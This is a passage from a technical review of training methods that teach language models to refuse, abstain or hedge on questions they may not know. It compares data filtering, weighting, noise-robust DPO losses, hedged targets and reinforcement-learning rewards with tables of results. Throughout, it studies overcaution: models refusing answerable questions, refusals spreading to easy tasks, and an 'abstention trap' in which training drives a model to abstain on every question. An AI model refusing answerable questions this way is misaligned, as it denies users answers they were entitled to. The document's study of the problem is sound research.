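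The final label therefore comes from the probe. This reduces the effect of luck, because one unlucky answer can't get a question labelled unknown if the model usually answers questions with similar activations correctly. It doesn't remove systematic errors, since a probe trained on a grader's mistakes can learn to predict them with confidence. An and colleagues compared two judge models and found less agreement on SciQ's science questions than on TriviaQA (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 against 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). They attribute this to questions with several valid answers but only one reference answer.

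Their main measure, reliability, combines two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones. It doesn't give the share of correct answers lost, but that share can be estimated from the F1 scores and the original model's accuracy. The estimates below are for TriviaQA and assume that training turned no correct answers into wrong ones. The probe reads the end of the question.

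| Model | Method | Reliability | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 34% | 92% |
| | Probe labels, no filter | 75.7 | 32% | 93% |
| | GeoDe | 77.1 | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 29% | 79% |
| | Probe labels, no filter | 73.3 | 27% | 74% |
| | GeoDe | 77.6 | 28% | 85% |
| | R-Tuning, all ten answers alike | 76.2 | 33% | 88% |

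On these estimates, GeoDe reduced refusals of known questions for Llama but not for Qwen, where its better score came from refusing more unknown questions. The Llama result is uncertain, because the two methods would have refused about the same share of known questions if R-Tuning turned correct answers into errors on 2 percent more of the test questions than GeoDe did.

The last row shows the strictest possible margin band, which keeps only questions whose ten answers were all right or all wrong. It scored higher than ordinary R-Tuning but probably refused more known questions, which fits the suspicion that models trained only on clear cases lean towards refusing. An and colleagues describe this band as inferior to their method, GeoDe. That is true of the GeoDe version in the table, but the version that reads the model's answer scored only 75.6.

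Distance from the boundary seems to matter. When An and colleagues trained Qwen on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary, reliability was 77.6, compared with 74.6 for the middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. Keeping more data lowered reliability to 75.6 for the farthest half and 75.4 for the farthest three-quarters. Keeping only the farthest sixteenth lowered it to 68.1.

A filter may also change the balance of known and unknown questions. With 20,000 training questions in every run, An and colleagues found that a larger share of known questions increased the number of both correct and wrong answers. A filter that happened to raise that share would therefore increase the number of correct answers even if it removed no wrong labels.

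One test measured correct answers directly, giving the model a document that contained the answer. The original model got 71.2 percent right. With probe labels and no filter, the trained model got 67.3 percent right and 13.0 percent wrong. GeoDe's filter reduced these to 51.5 and 9.2 percent, losing nearly 16 points of correct answers to avoid about 4 points of errors. That trade benefits only users who consider an error more than four times as bad as a correct answer is good. When the probe read the model's answer instead of the question, the filter raised correct answers from 54.8 to 55.8 percent and lowered wrong ones from 11.9 to 9.2 percent. Filtering by distance can therefore increase or reduce correct answers, depending on whether the probe reads the question or the answer.

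### Weighting by knowledge score

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps every question but gives those that the model knows better a larger weight in SFT. With five sampled answers per question, of which *k* are correct, the weight is

*w* = (*k* + 1)/6.

A question that the model answers correctly five times gets full weight in training, and one that it never answers correctly gets a sixth of that weight. The model is trained to express doubt only on questions it never answers correctly, so one lucky guess excludes a question from this training. The training target for the questions that remain is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. A question wrongly labelled unknown therefore has little weight, and the model still learns its answer along with the marker.

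The researchers measured unnecessary doubt as the share of the trained model's correct answers that carried the marker. The next table shows this share for Llama 3.2-3B, by weighting and by the grader that produced the scores.

| Method | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| Weighted, exact-match scores | 25.4% | 49.3% | 19.0% |
| Weighted, ROUGE scores | 14.5% | 37.7% | 11.0% |
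| Weighted, judge-model scores | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Equal weights, judge-model scores | 22.3% | 41.8% | 8.0% |

Replacing exact match with a judge model reduced unnecessary markers of doubt by more than half on all three datasets, and replacing equal weights with knowledge weights roughly halved them. This is some of the most direct evidence that better grading at the labelling stage prevents these markers. But the same judge also graded the final test, which may favour the model trained on its scores.

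Both changes also reduced the influence of the "I don't know" marker in training. On HaluEval, 48 percent of the questions had no correct answers according to the judge, but weighting reduced their share of the training weight to about 19 percent. If both models were equally accurate, the share of wrong answers that carried a marker appears to have fallen from about 70 to 56 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the model expressing doubt less often in general, though the remaining markers were also somewhat better placed, with 92 percent on wrong answers, compared with 88 percent without weighting.

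Ordinary accuracy was slightly lower than with standard fine-tuning, falling from 31.0 to 29.8 percent on HaluEval and from 20.4 to 18.5 percent on MedQA. The markers seem to be the cause, because when the researchers kept the weights but left the markers out, accuracy was 30.5 percent on HaluEval and 21.1 percent on MedQA.

### Losses that assume some pairs are wrong

Developers can also change the loss instead of the data. Two versions of DPO assume that each pair is labelled in the wrong order with probability ε, which is below one half. *M* is the DPO margin as before, and σ(*M*) measures how well the model fits the pair's labelled order.

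Conservative DPO, also known as label smoothing, mixes in a little of the opposite preference:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(*M*) − ε log σ(−*M*).

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as *M* grows, but this loss is lowest when σ(*M*) = 1 − ε. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) credit the method to a 2023 note by Mitchell. It is easy to try because PyTorch's *DPOLoss* has a setting for it, which defaults to zero.

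Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean data. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite preference instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(*M*) + ε log σ(−*M*)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct pairs. The two methods therefore differ from DPO in opposite directions on any single pair, as the weights in their gradients show. The last two columns use ε = 0.085.

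| Loss | Gradient weight | Weight at the start | Weight when σ(*M*) = 0.915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − σ(*M*) | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − σ(*M*) − ε | 0.415 | 0 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − σ(*M*) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Robust DPO takes a larger training step than DPO on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that correct pairs outnumber flipped ones, so the average step is larger in the right direction. In their analysis of a simplified model, robust DPO at noise rate ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data, which is 1.45 times as many at 8.5 percent noise and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

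In one test of the losses, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40 percent of the preferences flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. On a dialogue task with Llama-2-7b and ε set to 0.1, robust DPO again did best and conservative DPO did worst. The smoothing in conservative DPO can therefore do worse than no correction, even on the random flips it is meant for.

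### Smoothing and the missing correct answer

Most false unknowns don't fit this picture of noise, because their pairs rightly rank a refusal above a real mistake. Conservative DPO guards against the possibility that the mistake was the better reply, and neither loss brings back the correct answer. (Pairs that reject a correct answer because of a grading error do fit the picture.)

Smoothing could still help by stopping training on the pair before the refusal overtakes the correct answer, which happens at a factor of 12 in the lookup-table example. The next table shows the optimum of conservative DPO for β = 0.1, again assuming the two scores move equally. It includes higher noise rates because, according to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found 20 to 40 percent noise in preference data.

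| Assumed noise, ε | Factor at the optimum | Correct | Wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | about 145,000 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| 20% | 1,024 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 69 | 0.15 | under 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

At 8.5 percent, the rate of false unknowns in the evenly spread example, the optimum is far beyond the point where the refusal takes over. A short training run wouldn't reach the optimum, but smoothing would slow it only a little. The weight on the pair is 17 percent lower than DPO's at the start and 22 percent lower at a factor of 12.

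The developer would have to set ε, the assumed noise rate, to about 38 percent for training to stop where a refusal is as likely as the correct answer. At 40 percent, the correct answer stays more likely than a refusal, and the model still mostly refuses a question it really can't answer. For example, if the model began with a probability of 0.93 for one wrong answer, 0.05 for a refusal and 0.02 for the correct answer, the probability of a refusal would rise to 0.73. But at that setting ε no longer describes the label noise and only limits how far the model moves. Raising β has a similar effect. With ε at 8.5 percent and β at 0.5, the optimum is at a factor of about 11, just short of the point where a refusal becomes as likely as the correct answer.

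One-sided errors cause a further problem for both losses because they change the share of pairs in which the refusal is preferred. The earlier calculation for a network that can't tell known questions from unknown ones can be extended to both. If this share is *u*, σ(*M*) settles at *u* under DPO, at *u* + ε − 2*u*ε under conservative DPO, and at (*u* − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under robust DPO. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.085, the next table gives the factor by which the odds of refusing then change and the resulting probability of a refusal whose probability began at 0.05.

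| Share of pairs preferring the refusal | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.05) |
| 55% | 7 (0.28) | 5 (0.22) | 11 (0.37) |
| 60% | 58 (0.75) | 29 (0.60) | 136 (0.88) |

Robust DPO makes the imbalance worse. It assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions, so it corrects an observed 55 percent share of unknowns to about 56 percent. If the true share is 50 percent and false unknowns account for the other 5 points, this correction increases the error. Conservative DPO reduces the effect, although it did worse than robust DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests.

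A single value of ε also makes no use of the information the samples provide about each question. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) show in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* that the best amount of smoothing depends on how reliable each label is. If a label is right with probability *r*, smoothing of 2*r*(1 − *r*) minimises the expected squared error in the gradient. In the evenly spread example, the label "unknown" is wrong 27 percent of the time for a question with four correct answers in ten. The formula then gives ε = 0.40, which would stop training at a factor of about 8, before the refusal overtakes the answer. With three correct answers it gives only 0.20, which allows a factor of about 1,000. Smoothing by question would therefore protect little beyond the most doubtful cases, which a margin band already removes.

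The method that Huang and colleagues tested doesn't use this information, because ordinary preference data seldom contains repeated judgments of the same pair. It groups pairs by how strongly the model prefers one reply to the other, then counts how often the label differs from the model's preference. This could fail with false unknowns, because once a model has learned to prefer the refusal sentence, its preference matches the wrong labels and the method smooths those labels less. *RE-PO*, a more recent method, estimates the probability that each label is correct and would need testing for the same weakness.

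None of these tests measures refusals of answerable questions. Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews and dialogue, and Huang and colleagues used general instructions. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' comparison of different pairs for mixed questions.

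## Hedged answers for questions of middling accuracy

A developer can train the model to answer questions of middling accuracy and admit doubt, instead of dropping those questions. If a question is mislabelled, the model then expresses the wrong degree of confidence, but the user still sees the answer.

If a model answers a question correctly in four of ten samples, the training target could be a plain answer, a refusal, or an answer that begins "I'm about 40 percent confident". With only ten samples, the model's true accuracy on the question could well be 60 percent.

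The table gives the expected score for users who lose *c* points when they act on an error. It assumes they act on every plain answer, but act on a hedged one only if its stated confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*).

| True accuracy | Training target | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Plain answer | +0.25 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 0.4 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Hedged answer, "40 percent" | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
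| 0.6 | Plain answer | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Hedged answer, "40 percent" | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The hedged answer never scores below the refusal, and it lets users with different penalties make different choices. The labelling error can still make users lose points, however. At a true accuracy of 0.6, a user with *c* = 1 should act on the answer but ignores it, because the stated 40 percent is too low. Unlike a refusal, the hedged answer still gives this user something to check. If checking deducts 0.1 points and reveals any error, the hedged answer is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points.

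### Confidence stated before the answer

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of this idea with SFT, using the same questions and labels as their Absolute method. A question with no correct answers in ten still gets a refusal. Every other question gets one of the model's correct answers, with a prefix that depends on its sampled accuracy. In Confidence-Num the prefix is a percentage. In Confidence-Verb it is one of five phrases:

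- "I'm really not sure about this, but"
- "I'm not completely sure about this, but"
- "I don't have strong feelings either way, but"
- "I'm fairly confident that"
- "I'm absolutely certain that"

(The third is an odd choice, since it suggests indifference more than doubt.)

The table compares both versions with plain labels for Llama-2-Chat-13B, in percent. The last two columns show how often the model refused questions it had written itself and questions about papers it could not have seen.

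| Method | TriviaQA: prudence | TriviaQA: over-conservativeness | TriviaQA: accuracy | Own questions refused | Unseen papers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 | 8.0 | 34.2 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 | 5.1 | 87.3 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 | 3.6 | 79.9 |

All three methods trained on the same number of refusals, so the differences come from the wording of the targets. With verbal prefixes, the model refused far more questions about unseen papers and fewer than half as many of the questions it had written. This may be because the prefixes teach the model to place each question on a scale, with familiar questions far from the refusals.

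Hedging did not reduce spurious refusals on every dataset. On TriviaQA, over-conservativeness was slightly higher with verbal prefixes than with plain labels, and on the set of unambiguous Google searches it rose from 9.80 to 13.62 percent. Hedging helped on questions the model reliably answered correctly, although hedges are meant mainly for questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

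Accuracy fell only slightly in other sizes of the same model, from 69.07 to 68.12 percent for the 7B and from 84.55 to 83.10 percent for the 70B. It fell more in Baichuan2-Chat-7B, from 58.86 to 51.24 percent.

Part of the apparent benefit depends on the scoring. None of the five prefixes contains a phrase that Yang and colleagues count as a refusal, so "I'm really not sure about this, but Beethoven" counts as a full answer. Unnecessary doubt therefore doesn't raise the over-conservativeness score, and doubt about a wrong answer doesn't improve the prudence score. If one in ten of the answers that Confidence-Verb kept on TriviaQA began with the weakest phrase, and readers discarded them, the effective rate of over-conservativeness would be nearly 20 percent instead of 10.68 percent.

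### Doubt stated after the answer

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares a hedged target with a refusal more directly. When all five sampled answers were wrong, its standard method puts the "I don't know" marker after the reference answer, while a variant replaces the answer with the marker. The experiment shows how the two targets change a model's behaviour when the labels are the same, but it doesn't test middling accuracy, because the model seems not to know these answers at all.

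The table gives outcomes per 100 test questions, calculated from the paper's accuracy and uncertainty scores. With the marker alone, every marked reply is a refusal.

| Dataset | Target | Correct, no marker | Wrong, no marker | Correct, with marker | Wrong, with marker | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Answer and marker | 26 | 31 | 3 | 40 | 0 |
| | Marker alone | 21 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
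| MedQA | Answer and marker | 15 | 40 | 4 | 41 | 0 |
| | Marker alone | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| SciQ | Answer and marker | 60 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| | Marker alone | 53 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Keeping the answer in the target preserved five to eight correct answers per 100 questions without a marker of doubt, and a few more with one. But it also made the model express doubt about fewer questions, so more errors went unmarked. If readers discard every marked answer, the hedged target is better on HaluEval only if they consider an error less than about a third as bad as a correct answer is good. The corresponding limit is about a quarter on MedQA and three-quarters on SciQ.

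The marker's position also matters. When the researchers put it before the answer, as Yang and colleagues do with their prefixes, 26.8 percent of correct answers on HaluEval carried it, compared with 11.4 percent when it came after. They suggest that a marker at the end lets the model judge an answer it has already produced. But much of the difference comes from the model using the marker less often, since the share of wrong answers that carried it also fell, from about 77 to 56 percent.

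### A middle rank in preference pairs

Preference training can use hedged answers by ranking five kinds of reply, from best to worst:

1. A correct answer given with confidence.
2. A correct answer with a hedge.
3. A refusal.
4. A wrong answer with a hedge.
5. A wrong answer given with confidence.

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes an early example, a scoring guide for honesty that gives these replies 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reprints the guide.

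Guo and colleagues present the guide as a prompt for evaluating replies. For training, they took honesty ratings from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several replies to each instruction. They combined these with helpfulness and harmlessness ratings to choose DPO pairs, and put a target score in each prompt. GPT-4 rated the trained Mistral-7B model's honesty at an average of 8.80 out of 10 when the prompt asked for the highest honesty score, and 5.36 when it asked for the lowest. Ordinary DPO from the same starting model reached 8.78, so the method made honesty adjustable but barely increased it beyond what ordinary DPO achieved. They don't report how often the model refused or hedged, so we can't tell from these results whether the ranking prevents spurious refusals.

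There is a problem with using the ranking as it stands. It fixes the order of the replies, but the distances between them decide whether hedging ever pays. With scores from 5 down to 1, the expected scores at true accuracy *p* are:

- confident answer: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*
- hedged answer: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*
- refusal: 3

A confident answer, a hedged answer and a refusal all score 3 at *p* = 0.5. Above that, the confident answer scores highest, and below it the refusal does, so a hedged answer is never the single best reply. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the confident answer scores 2.6, the hedged answer 2.8 and the refusal 3.

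Drawing preference pairs at random from the ranking leads to the same result. If hedged answers to a question are correct 40 percent of the time, the refusal is preferred in 60 percent of its comparisons with them. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right would therefore learn to refuse.

Hedging is the best choice over a wide range of accuracies only if it takes little away from the value of a correct answer and prevents most of the harm from a wrong one. Suppose a confident answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.8 if correct and −0.2 if wrong, and a refusal scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, a hedged answer is the best reply for any *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. At *p* = 0.4, it scores 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for a refusal and −0.2 for a confident answer.

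DPO doesn't use these distances directly, but a developer could choose the pairs according to each question's sampled accuracy. For a question with four correct answers in ten, the chosen reply would be a correct answer with a hedge, and the rejected replies would be a refusal, a wrong answer and a confident correct answer. Preferring the hedged correct answer to the confident one reverses the top of the usual ranking, because a model can learn the right answers to its training questions, and the usual order would then teach it to answer even the doubtful ones confidently. If the question's true accuracy were 0.6, all the pairs would still favour the correct answer, and only the hedge would be too strong. Guo and colleagues' experiments don't test this design.

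### How well doubt matches accuracy

Hedges could spread to questions the model knows well, much as refusals do. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* has some evidence of this. On RefuNQ and SelfAware, two datasets unlike the training data, 17 to 20 percent of the model's correct answers carried the marker. On SelfAware the marker was also badly placed, appearing on 42 percent of answerable questions but only 16 percent of unanswerable ones. (Some of the doubt about answerable questions was justified, because a small model gets many of them wrong.)

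Better grading reduced unnecessary hedging too. On RefuNQ, 45.8 percent of correct answers had a marker when exact match was used to grade the sampled answers, compared with 19.7 percent when a judge model was used. Labelling errors can therefore still do harm by adding unnecessary markers, but the reader still gets the answer.

The same marker can also indicate different levels of accuracy on different subjects. With the standard method, marked answers were correct about 8 percent of the time on HaluEval and 22 percent on SciQ. Unmarked answers were correct 46 percent of the time on HaluEval, 27 percent on MedQA and 68 percent on SciQ. A reader who trusted unmarked answers would therefore be wrong more often than right on HaluEval and MedQA.

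Accurate percentages could give readers more information than a single marker. Yang and colleagues leave the calibration of stated confidence to future work, so their results don't show whether answers introduced as "about 40% confident" are right 40% of the time. There is reason to expect a mismatch, because the percentages come from samples at temperature 1, which can understate how often the temperature-0 answer is correct.

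Models with no special training in hedging provide a baseline. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail removed. The models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers, and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. Hedges were still informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent.

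Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for this wording, barely better than chance. The trained Llama 3.2-3B's markers have an AUROC of 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.65 on MedQA and 0.59 on SciQ. The questions and models differ too much for a close comparison, but training seems to somewhat improve where models express doubt.

DPO may weaken that effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT gave Qwen3-4B, another small open model, well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged 67.8 percent of its own errors on reasoning problems before DPO and 44.7 or 46.3 percent afterwards, depending on the training data.

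The first of these results may not carry over to pairs that contain hedges. For TriviaQA, *Know When You're Wrong* used an empty reply as the rejected one, so the pairs rewarded giving an answer and never rewarded expressing doubt. A developer who adds hedges through SFT and then runs DPO on plain answers and refusals should still check whether the model hedges afterward.

### How readers use hedges

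A hedge helps little if readers ignore it, and a hedged wrong answer is still an error. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to hedges by showing 210 participants recordings of GPT-4.1 working on a puzzle. In each recording, a human partner described a puzzle piece and the model picked one. Participants decided whether to accept the choice or intervene. About 36 percent of the choices were correct.

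The researchers split the participants into five groups. In the three groups below, the model's message included a precise description of the piece it had picked. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, the researchers used the right answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong choices and none of the correct ones. The third saw hedges wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high. The last column gives the score per 100 choices if accepting a wrong choice loses as many points as accepting a correct one gains.

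| Hedges | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 57.1% | −8 |
| Only on wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | +4 |
| Where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | −10 |

Readers accepted 59 percent of wrong choices without a hedge and 34 percent with one, so hedging reduced the harm from these errors but did not eliminate it.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful because they were badly placed. Of the choices that received a hedge, 69 percent were wrong, barely more than the 64 percent among all choices. Readers followed hedges even when they were misplaced, and accepted only 49 percent of correct choices that carried one, down from 87 percent. The overall differences between this group and the one without hedges were not statistically significant.

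The model's uncertainty was least useful when a wrong choice looked plausible. In a separate test of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, adding pieces similar to the right one raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent but hardly changed the models' uncertainty. If models failed similarly on factual questions, they would not hedge their most convincing errors.

These results are also relevant to the distances between the five ranks. Badly placed hedges reduced acceptance of correct choices at least as much as acceptance of wrong ones. If this held for factual questions, a hedge would never be the best reply for a user with *c* = 1, whatever the model's accuracy. The evidence is limited, since the model hedged on only 13 correct choices. Participants who declined a choice could also ask the model to explain or verify it, so a hedge on a correct choice might delay a real user without depriving them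 of the answer.

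## Reinforcement learning that rechecks knowledge during training

The remedies so far rely on knowledge labels that a researcher assigns before training, but reinforcement learning can work without stored labels. At each step the model tries a question several times, a grader scores every reply, and the scores determine whether abstaining becomes more or less likely. This helps avoid the problem of labels going out of date. However, unlucky samples and faulty grading can still teach a model to refuse questions it can answer, and refusals can spread from hard questions to easy ones even when no label is wrong.

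### One point, zero or minus one

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule with *c* = 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above 0.5.

They train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of replies to one question and gives each reply an advantage:

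advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose four of eight replies to the *Fidelio* question name Beethoven, two name someone else and two abstain. The mean reward is 0.25, so the abstentions are below average and become less likely. If two replies are correct, four are wrong and two abstain, the mean is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely.

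Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average percentages over the four sets. The remaining replies are abstentions. "Correctness only" is the same training, except that abstentions receive a reward of −1, as errors do.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Llama with documents: correct | Llama with documents: wrong |
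|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Correctness only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

When the models answered without documents, TruthRL's share of correct answers was 1 to 4 points below the untrained model's, while R-Tuning's was 12 to 13 points below. TruthRL also caused fewer refusals on other kinds of question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model refused 91.3 percent and the TruthRL model 2.7 percent.

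The "correctness only" row is a stricter baseline because it shows how many questions the model could have answered after similar training. TruthRL's share of correct answers was 6 to 10 points lower than this baseline, but it avoided about four to seven errors for each correct answer lost. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the abstentions were on questions the model could reliably answer.

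One of their experiments comes close to isolating the harm from outdated labels. They sampled 256 answers per question before training and labelled a question unknown if none was correct. During training, they gave 1 point for abstaining on these questions and −1 for any other reply, even a correct one. The label has no effect in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, because normalization turns rewards of 1 and −1 into the same advantages as 0 and −1. It matters only when the model correctly answers a question labelled unknown. Adding the labels lowered the average share of correct answers from 44.4 to 42.1 percent and left errors almost unchanged. Some of that drop could be chance variation between training runs.

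Faulty grading did far more damage. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of the CRAG questions, and its scores imply that it answered almost none correctly. This can happen because rejecting correct answers lowers the average reward for answering. If a grader accepts only a share *s* of correct answers and no wrong ones, answering earns 2*sp* − 1 on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is correct. That reward is positive only when *p* is above 1/(2*s*). A grader that rejects a quarter of the correct answers raises the break-even point from 0.5 to 0.67. One that rejects half of them makes abstaining at least as good as answering on every question, and new attempts don't help because the grader repeats its mistakes at every step.

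### Adjusting the reward to the group's success rate

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, released in May 2026, estimate how often the model succeeds when it tries. If a group contains *n* correct answers and *w* wrong ones, the estimate is *n*/(*n* + *w*), which leaves out abstentions. They compute the usual GRPO advantages and then add

1 − 2*n*/(*n* + *w*)

to the advantage of each abstention. This adds 1 if every attempt failed and subtracts 1 if every attempt succeeded. If the model made no attempts, nothing changes.

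Under TruthRL's rewards, an abstention already has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. TIAR's added term is positive in exactly the same cases, so it strengthens the existing incentive without changing when abstaining is favored. In a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the term raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63.

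The adjustment had little measured effect on lost answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B once each, with groups of eight, on 656 CRAG questions. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that a model should decline, for example because of a false premise. Llama's average accuracy was 72.6 percent with the adjustment and 72.7 percent without it. On six representative datasets, 84 to 85 percent of its abstentions were warranted in both cases. The adjusted model had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce.

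### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) reports much worse results with TruthRL's rewards. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions without supporting documents. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With 64 questions per step, the model soon abstained on every question. All the replies in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

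Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They sampled eight replies per question from two models on two datasets and looked at the groups of replies that could affect abstention. Most contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and training on any such group makes abstaining more likely. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers.

The KARL method changes both the rewards and the order of training. A question counts as solvable if at least one of eight replies is correct. On a solvable question, a correct answer earns 1, while an error or an abstention earns −1. On any other question, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. During the first half of training, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of replies without a correct answer has no effect on training. In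 the second half, all questions use KARL's own rewards.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: refused | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 87.4 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
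| TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

The model trained with KARL gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. But Llama's share of correct answers was 13.6 percentage points lower with KARL than with training for correctness on the same data, a relative drop of nearly a quarter.

KARL recovered many of the answers that TruthRL lost, but it also made more errors. For Llama, its rate of correct answers was 7.8 points higher than TruthRL's, and its error rate was 5.2 points higher. For Qwen, the increases were 14.4 and 19.1 points, so a user who gives errors and correct answers equal weight would prefer TruthRL's model.

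Rechecking whether a question is solvable explains only part of the gain. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's rewards from the start, without the simpler reward, Llama answered 36.0 percent of Natural Questions correctly, barely more than with TruthRL. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, the new rewards accounted for most of the gain, raising correct answers from 39.0 to 52.7 percent. The full method reached 57.7 percent.

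### Luck in a group of eight

Fresh attempts still give only a small sample for each question. KARL's training run goes through its 19,200 questions once, with eight replies to each, fewer than the ten draws behind many fixed labels. TIAR's 20 steps of 64 questions cover its training set about twice. With so few passes, any averaging of the noise has to come mostly from similar questions.

The effect of an unlucky group of attempts depends on how the method uses the group. TruthRL and TIAR in effect compare the number of wrong answers with the number of correct ones. If *p* = 0.6 and a group contains three attempts, wrong answers are in the majority 35 percent of the time, and the group then makes abstaining more likely. The other 65 percent of groups make it less likely, so the average effect is in the right direction. Noise slows learning but doesn't change the break-even point.

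KARL checks only whether any reply was correct. On a question with *p* = 0.3, the model fails all of eight attempts 5.8 percent of the time and all of three attempts 34 percent of the time. If all eight replies are failed attempts, they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing from the group. The harm comes when some replies are abstentions and the remaining attempts all fail, because the abstentions then earn a reward. Abstentions also make this outcome more likely, since they leave fewer attempts that could produce a correct answer. The table gives the chance that KARL treats a question as unsolvable.

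| Attempts among eight replies | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 10% |

This shifts KARL's break-even point. Calculated from its normalized rewards, the point is about 0.22 for a model that nearly always answers and about 0.5 for one that nearly always abstains. For a question with *p* = 0.3, the rewards can therefore favor answering at the start of training and abstaining by the end, even though the model knows the answer at least as well as before. The low initial break-even point may also explain some of KARL's extra errors, since TruthRL's stays at 0.5 throughout.

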